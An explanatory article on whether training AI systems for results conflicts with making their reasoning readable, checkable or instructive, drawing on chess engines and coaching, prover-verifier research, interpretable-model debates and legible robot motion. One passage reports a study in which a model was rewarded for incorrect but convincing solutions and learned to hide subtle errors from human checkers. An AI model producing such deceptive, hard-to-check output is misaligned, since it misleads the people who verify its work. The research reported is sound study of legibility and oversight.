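# Training AI to win and training AI to explain: whether the two goals conflict

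## Training for results and training for explanation

Developers can train an AI system to get results, such as a won game, a correct answer or a judge's vote. They can also train it to give reasoning that people can follow, check or learn from. Researchers have studied both aims in chess programs, robots, planning software and language models, and in some of those settings improving one has made the other somewhat worse. The size of this tradeoff depends a good deal on what "explanation" means, because the word has at least five meanings.

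Chess engines, which are programs that pick strong moves, are a simple example of getting results without explaining them. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, consider it almost impossible to rate on the human scale, because a person would first have to win or draw at least a handful of games against it. For any position, the engine outputs a best move and an evaluation, which is a number for how good the position is, but it does not annotate moves. Websites add labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" afterwards, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls such engines "silent experts".

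Roman Vidonyak, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), is close to the opposite case. He coaches Javokhir Sindarov, who won the 2026 Candidates Tournament by a point and a half and earned a world championship match against Gukesh Dommaraju (ChessBase, *The hour of the seconds*, 2026). In an interview with Sagar Shah, *Coach Roman Vidonyak* (2026), Vidonyak described roughly 150 days of training camps with Sindarov, working eight hours a day at a board without an engine. He divides a grandmaster's skill into 17 parts, keeps thousands of positions for each, and grades the student on each part from C minus to A plus.

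An interview with a successful coach is weak evidence about coaching. Sindarov had been a grandmaster for more than five years when the camps began in January 2025, other people worked with him too, and nobody can say how he would have played without Vidonyak. A series of psychology experiments tested whether the best performers give the best advice, using ordinary people. In *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players, and the best players' advice helped them no more than other players' advice. The Psychologist, a magazine that reported on the work, notes that the experiments covered only the short term and that long lists of good suggestions might have helped people more if they had had more time. The researchers do not conclude that skill is never a sign of good advice.

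Vidonyak does use engines, away from the student. He told Shah that without one, only a "super grandmaster" could compose exercises so precisely. The engine evaluates positions correctly, and the coach decides which position the student needs that day. He also said that AI could not make that choice, but this is a coach's opinion of his own profession, and nobody in the interview tested it.

### What a training objective rewards

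A modern AI system contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A training objective is a rule that scores the system's outputs. Training changes the parameters in small steps to raise the score. The system improves at what the rule scores, and everything else about it changes only as a side effect.

A performance objective is a training signal that rewards only the result, such as a won game or a correct final answer. An explanation objective rewards what a stated audience can do with the output, such as following, checking or learning from it. Developers can also combine the two in one reward. The distinction depends on what is rewarded and has little to do with how the output looks. A language model may write pages of reasoning under a pure performance objective, but if only the final answer is rewarded, the reasoning can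 drift into any form that helps the model get that answer right.

In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, receives a reward, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran a simple version of this as a baseline. They gave a language model grade-school mathematics problems and used a small program to compare its final answer with the known one. The model earned the reward if the two answers matched, regardless of the working it showed.

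Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model or a slower procedure. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, used distillation in a loop. A search through possible continuations improved on the network's first guess at a move, and training then taught the network to produce the improved guess without the search. Bhaskar and colleagues distilled text, starting with a language model that had little chess training and teaching it the format of a chess explanation from several thousand examples written by a larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol.

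A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Writing it tends to make the answer more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to be an explanation, because it can help the model without being of much use to a reader. People are tempted to treat it as one because it is in ordinary words.

### How a chess engine chooses, and how players measure strength

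A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation. Suppose White is choosing between a knight move and a rook move. After the knight move, Black has one reply that leaves White three pawns ahead and another that leaves White one pawn behind. After the rook move, Black's replies leave White ahead by 0.4 or 0.6 pawns. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the knight move leaves White one pawn behind and the rook move leaves White 0.4 pawns ahead. The engine therefore plays the rook move. It applies the same rule at every level of a tree of moves and replies, searching one half-move deep, then two, then three, until time runs out.

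The tree grows too fast for a complete search, since a typical position offers between 20 and 40 moves. Engines therefore cut off unpromising branches early and follow forcing moves, such as checks, further than the rest. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average at a depth of 50 half-moves, which still comes to about 640 million positions (1.5 to the power of 50). The engine's literal reason for preferring one move is a comparison across all of these positions, each evaluated by a neural network that outputs a number without any grounds for it. It is hard to see how a complete answer to "why this move?" could be put into words a player could use.

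Engines express evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 originally meant an advantage worth one extra pawn, but Stockfish's developers have since recalibrated the scale so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning. An evaluation of 0.00 means that both sides have equal chances and, in practice, that the game will almost certainly be a draw.

Besides the best move and the number, an engine gives a main line, or principal variation, which is the sequence of best moves it calculates for both sides. In one endgame that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the line for Black begins with a pawn reaching the last rank and becoming a queen, with check. White's king captures the new queen, and Black's king takes White's rook. The main line is the nearest thing to a reason in the engine's output, but the player still has to work out why the tempting alternatives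 fail.

Players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Sindarov's rating in 2026 was 2776, according to chessstats.app, and his coach Vidonyak's was 2442 in July of that year. With a 334-point advantage, Sindarov's expected score per game against Vidonyak is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.835)), or about 0.87. Over ten games, Vidonyak could expect a little more than one point.

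Ratings predict scores only among players whose ratings come from the same pool of games. A rating of 2700 on the international federation's list is not equivalent to 2700 on the chess site Lichess. Only a few dozen players in the world are above 2700 on the federation's list, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 in Lichess blitz (fast games). Frequent draws also keep rating differences small. The Stockfish developers call a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing win, but the winner's score is 58.5 per cent, which corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 points.

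### Five things a good explanation can be

Researchers have one accepted scale for strength but none for explanation. Studies that report "better explanations" have measured quite different properties, five of which recur in the research.

| Notion | Definition | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The audience can follow the text step by step | Ratings of clarity; questions about what a given step means |
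| Checkable | The audience accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, even when someone designed the incorrect ones to convince | Share of correct and of incorrect outputs that the audience judges rightly |
| Faithful | The explanation matches what it explains | Differs by study: same final answer, same moves, or same causes |
| Persuasive | The audience comes to believe the claim, whether or not it is true | Belief before and after |
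| Instructive | The audience does better afterwards because of the explanation | Results on new tasks, compared with people who did not get the explanation |

In easy cases, an explanation has all five qualities. A good teacher's proof of a theorem is clear, and the class can verify it. It gives the real reason the theorem holds, convinces the class, and helps them solve the next problem faster. Cases where an explanation has only some of these qualities are more useful, and several have turned up in experiments.

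Bhaskar and colleagues compared five language models that write chess explanations. One of them, a small model from earlier research called C1-4B, scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency, about level with the largest commercial models. But it lost all 32 of its test games, and in ordinary positions from human games only 38.8 per cent of its recommended moves were acceptable, meaning that they gave up less than ten percentage points of expected win rate. The researchers' own model, QUEEN, had the lowest fluency score of the five, 4.45, and the highest rate of acceptable moves, 97.1 per cent. All the fluency scores are near the top of the scale, and five models are too few to show that fluency and strength trade off, but they are enough to show that a player can learn very little about whether to make a move from how well its explanation reads.

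Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their model only for correct final answers. It became good at solving the problems, but its written solutions got longer, worked through each question in several different ways and became largely unintelligible. Before this training, human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Afterwards, they were slower and made more mistakes.

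For these contractors, solutions became harder to read and harder to check together, but a solution can be easy to check and hard to read, or the reverse. A computer program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, even when the proof runs to many thousands of lines and a mathematician may be unable to follow a page of it. A short solution in plain English can read smoothly and still contain an error in its first line. One of the flawed solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print made its mistake when turning the words of the problem into an equation. The algebra after that is correct, so a reader who doesn't go back to the question will miss the error.

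Suppose a chess coach looks up a position with an engine, then tells the class that the knight belongs on d5 because no pawn can drive it away. The move is good and the claim about the pawns is true, and the class can verify both. But the coach chose the move only because the engine recommended it. The explanation is a sound argument for the move but a false account of how the coach chose it.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability, which gives an account of a model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct, from the property they study, which lets someone verify a solution while ignoring how the model found it. For example, anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051 without learning how the solver found 83. They add that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right when the output is a single answer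 that somebody can check before acting on it, but it is less convincing when people have to predict what a system will do next. The coach's students, relying on the story about pawns, will guess wrong in any position where the engine chooses another square.

QUEEN draws on the internal signals of an existing chess network called Leela, so it could have learned to copy Leela's preferred move and attach a justification afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues checked 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good, and QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's in 538, so it was not simply copying. This doesn't show whether the written reasons produced the choice, because a model could form its own preference without words and add the reasons later.

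Persuasion and checkability are easy to confuse in an experiment because both involve an audience that agrees. The difference appears only with false claims. If a reader accepts every solution and half the solutions are wrong, the reader's judgements are right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Yet every writer would get full marks on a measure that counts only how often the reader agrees.

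In some training runs, Kirchner and colleagues told their model to play a "sneaky" role and rewarded it for incorrect solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtle error, and the human contractors caught fewer of them. The researchers caution that this part of the human test was a pilot with design flaws.

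Vidonyak teaches more through well-chosen positions than through commentary. He told Shah that a year before the Candidates, defending bad positions was not Sindarov's strength. By his account, the two then worked through almost 200 defensive positions and played several of them out, and Sindarov went on to hold a very difficult draw against Fabiano Caruana at the tournament. A position given without commentary makes no claim for the student to believe or check, and it doesn't explain anyone's reasoning. It has still taught the student something if the student defends better afterwards because of it.

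The reverse also happens. In *Tips From the Top*, people believed that advice from the best performers had helped them more, although it had not. They had not been told how well their advisors played, but the best performers gave more advice, and readers apparently mistook quantity for quality. A questionnaire that asks people whether an explanation helped them therefore measures persuasion. To find out whether the explanation taught them anything, researchers have to give them a new task and compare their results with those of people who never saw it.

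### Why each notion needs a named audience

Every definition in the table needs a specified audience. A main line of twelve moves may be a full explanation to a grandmaster, who sees at once why the alternatives fail, but meaningless to a beginner. Vidonyak insists on knowing a student and their problems before he picks a position, and an exercise that suits Sindarov would teach most club players nothing.

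Even an engine's evaluation is calibrated to particular players. In Stockfish, +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning when the engine plays itself at one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Two amateurs who reach the same position have different chances, and a player can win from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak.

Kirchner and colleagues tested checkability by training a large model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and varying the size of the checker. The method worked when training the checker had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the large model. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the checker was as large as the writer, the answers were good but the solutions were hard to check. The researchers acknowledge that better settings might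 have fixed the problems at both extremes. A description of the audience should also include how much time it had. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, and the same people might have given quite different results with half an hour.

Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process behind an output, does not depend on anyone's opinion of it, but how much detail it needs depends on the audience. A printout of all 240 million parameters of Leela, with every multiplication Leela performs on a given position, would be perfectly faithful, but no chess player could use it. Any shorter account leaves something out, and whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who wants to predict the next move can ignore many details that an engineer looking for a fault would need.

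Researchers increasingly use language models as the audience for explanations because they are cheap and fast. The fluency scores in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues come from GPT-5.6-Sol, which received Stockfish's best lines along with each explanation and was told to rate it as a grandmaster would. The scores do not show whether a club player without those lines would find the same text clear.

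### Two meanings of "legible"

Many papers use "legible" where the table has "checkable", but "legible" has a second technical meaning that can mislead people who read across fields. In robotics, a movement is legible if an observer can tell from it what the robot is trying to do. For example, a robot arm moves legibly if it swings wide to the left early on, so that a person at the table can see it is going for the left-hand cup. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if its audience accepts it when it is correct and is not fooled by similar-looking incorrect solutions. They also define this formally, with two conditions.

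In robotics, a movement is legible if an observer can guess its goal before it ends. Research on language models applies the word to a finished answer in which a reader can find any error. A robot can signal its destination perfectly while reaching for the wrong cup, and a student's solution can be easy to check line by line without showing what the student will try next. Programmers may call code legible because a person can trace its execution, find its bugs, or summarise its purpose. A result about one of these abilities is not evidence about another unless someone has measured both in the same audience.

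## Why the two goals might pull apart

The usual argument that training for results works against explanation has four premises:

1. A reward for results takes no account of how the system reaches them.
2. Several different strategies reach good results.
3. Some of the best strategies are hard for the audience to follow.
4. Training finds those strategies.

If all of this is true, a system trained only to win or to answer correctly may well end up with a strategy that people cannot follow. Training it to explain itself as well would necessarily make it perform worse only if every one of the best strategies is hard to follow. If some of them are easy to follow, a developer who also rewards explanation could steer the system towards one of those without losing performance.

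A reward for results ignores form by definition, but that alone does not push a system towards obscurity. Before Kirchner and colleagues trained their mathematics model by rewarding correct answers, it wrote solutions that people could check. If obscure solutions had not helped it in some way, there would have been no obvious reason for its writing to change so much.

There is good evidence that several strategies can reach the same result. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Breiman described training a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting values. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. It also occurs with simpler models, such as linear equations that use five variables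 out of a possible 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Bhaskar and colleagues found chess positions with five or more nearly equal moves, but in other positions only one move saves the game.

The most disputed part of the argument is whether the best strategies are hard to follow. The strategies people can follow are a subset of all strategies, so the best of them can at most match the best overall. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

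Training doesn't reliably find the best strategies. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. When several solutions are about equally good, which one training reaches may depend on chance, and the developer may get a readable one without training for readability.

### What a combined reward does

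Let P(s) be the performance of a system s, and let E(s) be its score on one measure of explanation for a stated audience. A developer who cares about both can train the system to maximise

$$P(s) + \lambda E(s), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

λ (lambda) is how much performance the developer will give up for one more unit of explanation. Suppose some system has both the highest possible P and the highest possible E. Any system that falls short on either has a lower combined score, P + λE, so perfect training with any positive λ produces a system with the highest possible P. Adding λE can lower performance only if no system maximises both, and even then a small λ may have no effect.

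The loss also has an upper limit. Write s₀ for the best system on P alone and s_λ for the best system on the combined reward. Since s_λ has at least as high a combined score as s₀,

$$P(s_0) - P(s_\lambda) \le \lambda\,[E(s_\lambda) - E(s_0)]$$

With λ = 0.1, for example, a 20-point gain in explanation (E) lowers performance (P) by at most 2 points. When P is accuracy and E is checkability, researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

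The frontier is the set of systems for which improving P or E would worsen the other. Perfect training on the combined reward always produces a system on the frontier. A larger λ either produces a system with more explanation and less performance or leaves the result unchanged. Below the frontier, it is possible to improve one without worsening the other, and sometimes to improve both.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) measures how accuracy changes as predictions become easier to inspect. The method classifies a new case by a weighted vote of known examples, and one setting controls how many examples carry real weight. When fewer do, a person checking a prediction has less to look at. With equal weight on all examples, accuracy averaged about 70 per cent over 55 datasets. The most accurate settings spread the weight over the equivalent of 11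 to 29 per cent of the examples, so moving to them from equal weights improved accuracy and made predictions easier to inspect. Narrowing the vote further made inspection easier still but reduced accuracy. However, the paper measures ease of inspection only by counting examples, and even a short list may make little sense to a reader.

Real training seldom reaches the frontier, because data is limited and training stops when time or money runs out. Training on P alone therefore usually falls short of the highest possible P, and adding λE may raise or lower the P that training reaches. The measured performance loss from adding λE is the performance after training on P alone minus the performance after training on both, and with imperfect training it can be zero or negative. For instance, a preference for simple models can stop a system from fitting chance patterns in its training data, which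 improves its predictions on new cases.

Explanation can also raise performance by letting people correct the system. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple ones. This is a participant's account of one project, and no second team worked on the same records with opaque models. Still, it shows how comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset can miss this benefit of interpretability, since no one can correct the data.

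### One move for the engine and another for the pupil

In an invented chess position, the best move depends on who will play on from it. A strong engine wins 80 per cent of the time after move A and 74 per cent after move B. Move A needs nine exact follow-up moves, and a pupil would find each with probability 0.9. If the pupil misses any of them, the chance of winning falls to 30 per cent. Move B needs three, each of which the pupil would find with probability 0.95, and missing any of them leaves a 50 per cent chance of winning.

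The pupil finds all nine moves after A with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and all three after B with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The pupil's chances of winning are therefore

$$A: \quad 0.387 \times 0.80 + 0.613 \times 0.30 \approx 0.49$$

$$B: \quad 0.857 \times 0.74 + 0.143 \times 0.50 \approx 0.71$$

The engine should play A, but a coach should show the pupil B unless the pupil is strong enough to play A well. If a player found each required move in both lines with the same probability, A would become the better choice once that probability passed about 0.983.

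Let P be the engine's winning chance and E the pupil's, and suppose one move has to serve both. Choosing B over A lowers P by 6 percentage points and raises E by about 21, so the combined reward, P + λE, is higher for B when λ is above roughly 0.28. Below that, the engine still plays A and the explanation term has no effect. A third move that won 80 per cent of the time for the engine and 71 per cent for the pupil would remove the conflict.

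Another option is to let the engine give two outputs, playing A in its own games and recommending B to the pupil. This does not weaken the engine's play. The recommendation is instructive, since the pupil wins more often by following it, but it does not explain why the engine played A. Anyone who wants a faithful account of the engine's play still has to deal with those nine moves.

### When a good demonstration is not the best action

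*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that the best action for getting a result can differ from the best action for teaching someone else to get it. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what a person wants from what they do. Standard methods assume that the person acts like an expert, collecting as much reward as possible. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

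In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out considering every value of θ equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

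The person should make one paperclip and one staple when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although a pure expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The two are equal when θ is 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92.

The theorem says that such games exist and makes no claim about how common they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program playing the person steered a robot across a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself. The expert program went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching program chose its path τ (tau) by maximising

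$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward the path earns. The second penalizes the path for differing from what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those preferences. This has the same form as P + λE, with η (eta) as the weight on teaching. In the illustrated example, the teaching program visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot lost less reward after watching the teaching program than after watching the expert.

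Teaching benefits the person in these games, even without a separate reward for it, because the shared reward includes what the robot does afterwards. A performance objective can thus favour instruction by itself whenever the result depends on what the learner does next. A chess engine's objective doesn't favour instruction, because the engine's score doesn't change when a pupil loses a game.

Both players in the simulations were programs, and people may find teaching harder. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a person may find it easier to do a task nearly as well as possible than to choose the demonstration that would teach a robot best, because choosing also requires thinking about how the robot learns. How well teaching works also depends on the learner. In the simulations, the robot did best when it expected the person to be good but imperfect.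 A robot that expected perfection could not tell apart preferences that lead to the same best path. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied learners that don't know all the features the expert's reward depends on, and proposed that the expert first teach the learner about some of the missing features.

### Do accurate models have to be hard to follow?

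Statisticians have argued about this for 25 years, mostly over models that use a table of data to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In this debate, an interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, so its explanation necessarily matches what the model computes. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

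Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict. His main example compared a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions, with a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent in diagnosing diabetes. For interpretability, Breiman gave trees an A+ and forests an F; for prediction, he gave trees a B and forests an A+. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then study the accurate model, and argued that a forest could reveal more about which variables matter than a simple equation could.

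Rudin called it a myth that there is necessarily a tradeoff. One of her objections concerns the trees. CART, the 1984 program that Breiman used, builds a tree one question at a time and never searches for the best tree of a given size. A poor result from CART may therefore reflect a weak search, and a small, accurate tree might exist that CART could not find. Rudin recommends searching directly for the model that minimises

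$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where size might be the number of rules or of end points in a tree. With λ = 0.01, the model gains another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. One such search produced three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

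Her other argument starts from the Rashomon effect. If very many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are probably simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven methods were between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent accurate, and their scores varied by two or three points from one test to the next. An interpretable model scored highest. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2 per cent, and a single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72 per cent. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well as a black box.

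The argument requires that there be many good models and that each complicated model have a simpler one close to it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out these conditions formally. Randomness in outcomes makes the first condition more likely to hold. No model can predict perfectly who will repay a loan, and a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so the analyst has to move to simpler models. A larger share of these are about equally good, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found for trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

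Rudin and colleagues say the argument fails when a complicated rule fixes every outcome with no randomness, because there may then be very few good models and none of them simple. The same problem arises in explaining an existing model, since its outputs are fixed and a simpler description will usually miss some of them. Both conditions apply to chess, where a position has a definite result with best play and an explanation of Stockfish has to describe an evaluation that already exists. The credit data therefore give little reason to expect a short, accurate account of an engine's evaluations. There is more hope for explaining the choice of move, because when several moves are nearly equal, a program can pick the one that is easiest to explain.

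Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offered a partial reconciliation. Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and CART trees as simple, and these often are less accurate. Rudin also counts generalised additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

A reader can see from the curve for age how the predicted risk changes between ages 20 and 60. In a linear model, that curve would have to be a straight line.

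Recent comparisons offer evidence for both sides. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict tradeoff. But in *TabArena* (2025), a larger public ranking of methods, the best version of a leading additive model had an Elo rating of 1292, against 1569 for the best neural network. With that gap, the network would be expected to beat the additive model on about 83 per cent of datasets. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, however, and a method can win often by tiny margins. *TabArena* also reports how far the lowest error on each dataset lies below a given method's error. The average was 14.4 per cent for the additive model and 6.4 per cent for the network. If the additive model were wrong in 10 cases out of 100, a gap of 14.4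 per cent would mean that the best method was wrong in about 8.6.

Black boxes have also improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a ranking from October 2026 in which neural networks trained in advance on many tables lead by a wide margin. On 44 datasets with numerical outcomes, the top network rated 1497 and the best linear model 793. This is consistent with Rudin's view that linear models are too simple, but the ranking includes no modern additive model, so it can't settle the dispute. It does weaken her 2025 remark that very complex networks had made no progress on noisy problems. On 98 classification datasets, the top network rated 1405, compared with 1169 for the best version of CatBoost, a strong tree-based method.

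These results suggest that interpretable models lose a modest amount of performance on tabular data on average, and almost none on many individual problems. The loss should be larger where inputs matter mainly in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on such data. Chess is an extreme case, since the value of a knight on d5 depends on almost everything else on the board.

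Making a model interpretable may take more time and expertise even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that building an interpretable model as accurate as a black box can require a lot of specialist knowledge. A team without enough time and expertise may therefore lose a lot of accuracy where another team would lose none.

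The comparisons also measure accuracy much more carefully than explanation. They mostly call a model interpretable because of its form, without testing whether readers can use it. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) observes that equally accurate additive models can produce very different curves, and that the best choice depends on the user. *Improving Explanations* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement over the tradeoff to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability.

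Language models complicate the argument further, because a chain of thought can help both the model and the reader. A model that multiplies two long numbers can write down partial products to use in later steps, and a reader can check the work from the same lines. A reward for correct answers therefore also favours text that people can use, but only up to a point, because shorthand that readers couldn't follow would help the model just as much.

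## Plans and movements that people can predict

People who work next to a robot may not need to know its reasons if they can tell what it is about to do. This kind of predictability can require extra actions or a longer path, which are fairly easy to measure. The robots and planning programs in this research mostly choose what to do by searching for the most efficient option, without any training. A developer can therefore write the tradeoff into the search and see how much efficiency is lost.

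### Two models of the same task

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It uses a model of the task, which lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and each action's cost, requirements and effects. The optimal plan is the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost in this model. It can look like a mistake to a person watching the robot if that person has a different idea of what the robot's actions cost and require.

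*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block from one place to another. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the robot's torso, and Fetch could topple over if it skipped this step before driving. An observer who doesn't know about the danger would expect only the other three actions, so the tuck would seem unnecessary.

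One way to avoid the confusion is to change the plan. Researchers call a plan explicable if the robot can carry it out and it is close to what the observer expects. They usually measure closeness by cost. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the observer's model of the robot. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. An explicable plan reaches the goal in M_R and satisfies

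$$C(\pi, M_H) \approx C^*(M_H)$$

In the robot's own model, such a plan may have a much higher cost than the optimal plan's, C*(M_R), and the difference is the performance lost. Fetch can't follow the plan the observer expects because doing so would tip it over. A robot can instead keep its optimal plan and correct the observer's model.

### Movements that reveal a goal

A similar problem arises with a single movement, such as reaching for a cup. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible, in the robotics sense, if it quickly reveals the goal to observers who don't know it. When two cups stand close together, the predictable reach goes straight to one of them, but for much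 of the way an observer can't tell which.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They represent the observer's expectations by a cost C, which is low for movements that seem efficient. Suppose the robot's hand has followed a path ξ (xi) from its start S to a point Q. Let V_G(Q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to a goal G, and let P(G) be the probability that the observer gave that goal before the movement began. The observer's probability for G is then proportional to

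$$\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

A goal is therefore likely if the path so far, completed in the best way, would cost little more than going there directly. The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

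The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, so early clues count for more than late ones. For example, f(t) can be the time remaining.

The cost of the path so far, C[ξ_{S→Q}], is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and a detour does not directly affect the score. The score depends on how much the cost of reaching the true goal has fallen compared with the others, and swinging away from the wrong cup increases that difference.

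In an invented example, two cups stand four units ahead of the hand, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right. Cost is the length of the path, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the target. If the hand goes straight for the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of 0.61 when the hand is two units ahead. If the hand has swung two units to the right by then, the probability is 0.80, but the whole path is 23 per cent longer. Animators also exaggerate movements to make them easier to predict. In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, the exaggeration resulted from maximising the score, without a programmed rule to exaggerate.

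With the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used in their examples, a wider swing always raises the score, however odd the movement becomes. They therefore added a limit, C[ξ] ≤ β (beta), on how inefficient the path may look.

In an online experiment, 432 people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined how the hand would move to a known goal and then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. On a seven-point scale, they rated the straight movement 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated movement scored 6.75 and the straight one 5.73, where random guessing would score 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2 per cent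 of the variation between responses.

The straight reach wasn't more predictable when HERB made it. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought the hand would come from the side because it was too big to fit past the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The score was based on a notion of efficiency that these people didn't share.

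A second experiment tested the limit, β, with 297 people and the moving dot. Legibility rose as β increased to 40 and then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with no exaggeration or a limit of 320. At 320, more of them suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal. The path at 320 is both longer and harder to interpret than the path at 40, so it lies well below the frontier.

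Legible movement can also improve the result when a person and a robot share a task. In a physical collaboration experiment reported in Dragan (2015), *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, predictable and legible motion improved task performance as well as people's trust and comfort. The performance measure included what the person did in response to the robot, much as the shared reward did in the paperclip game.

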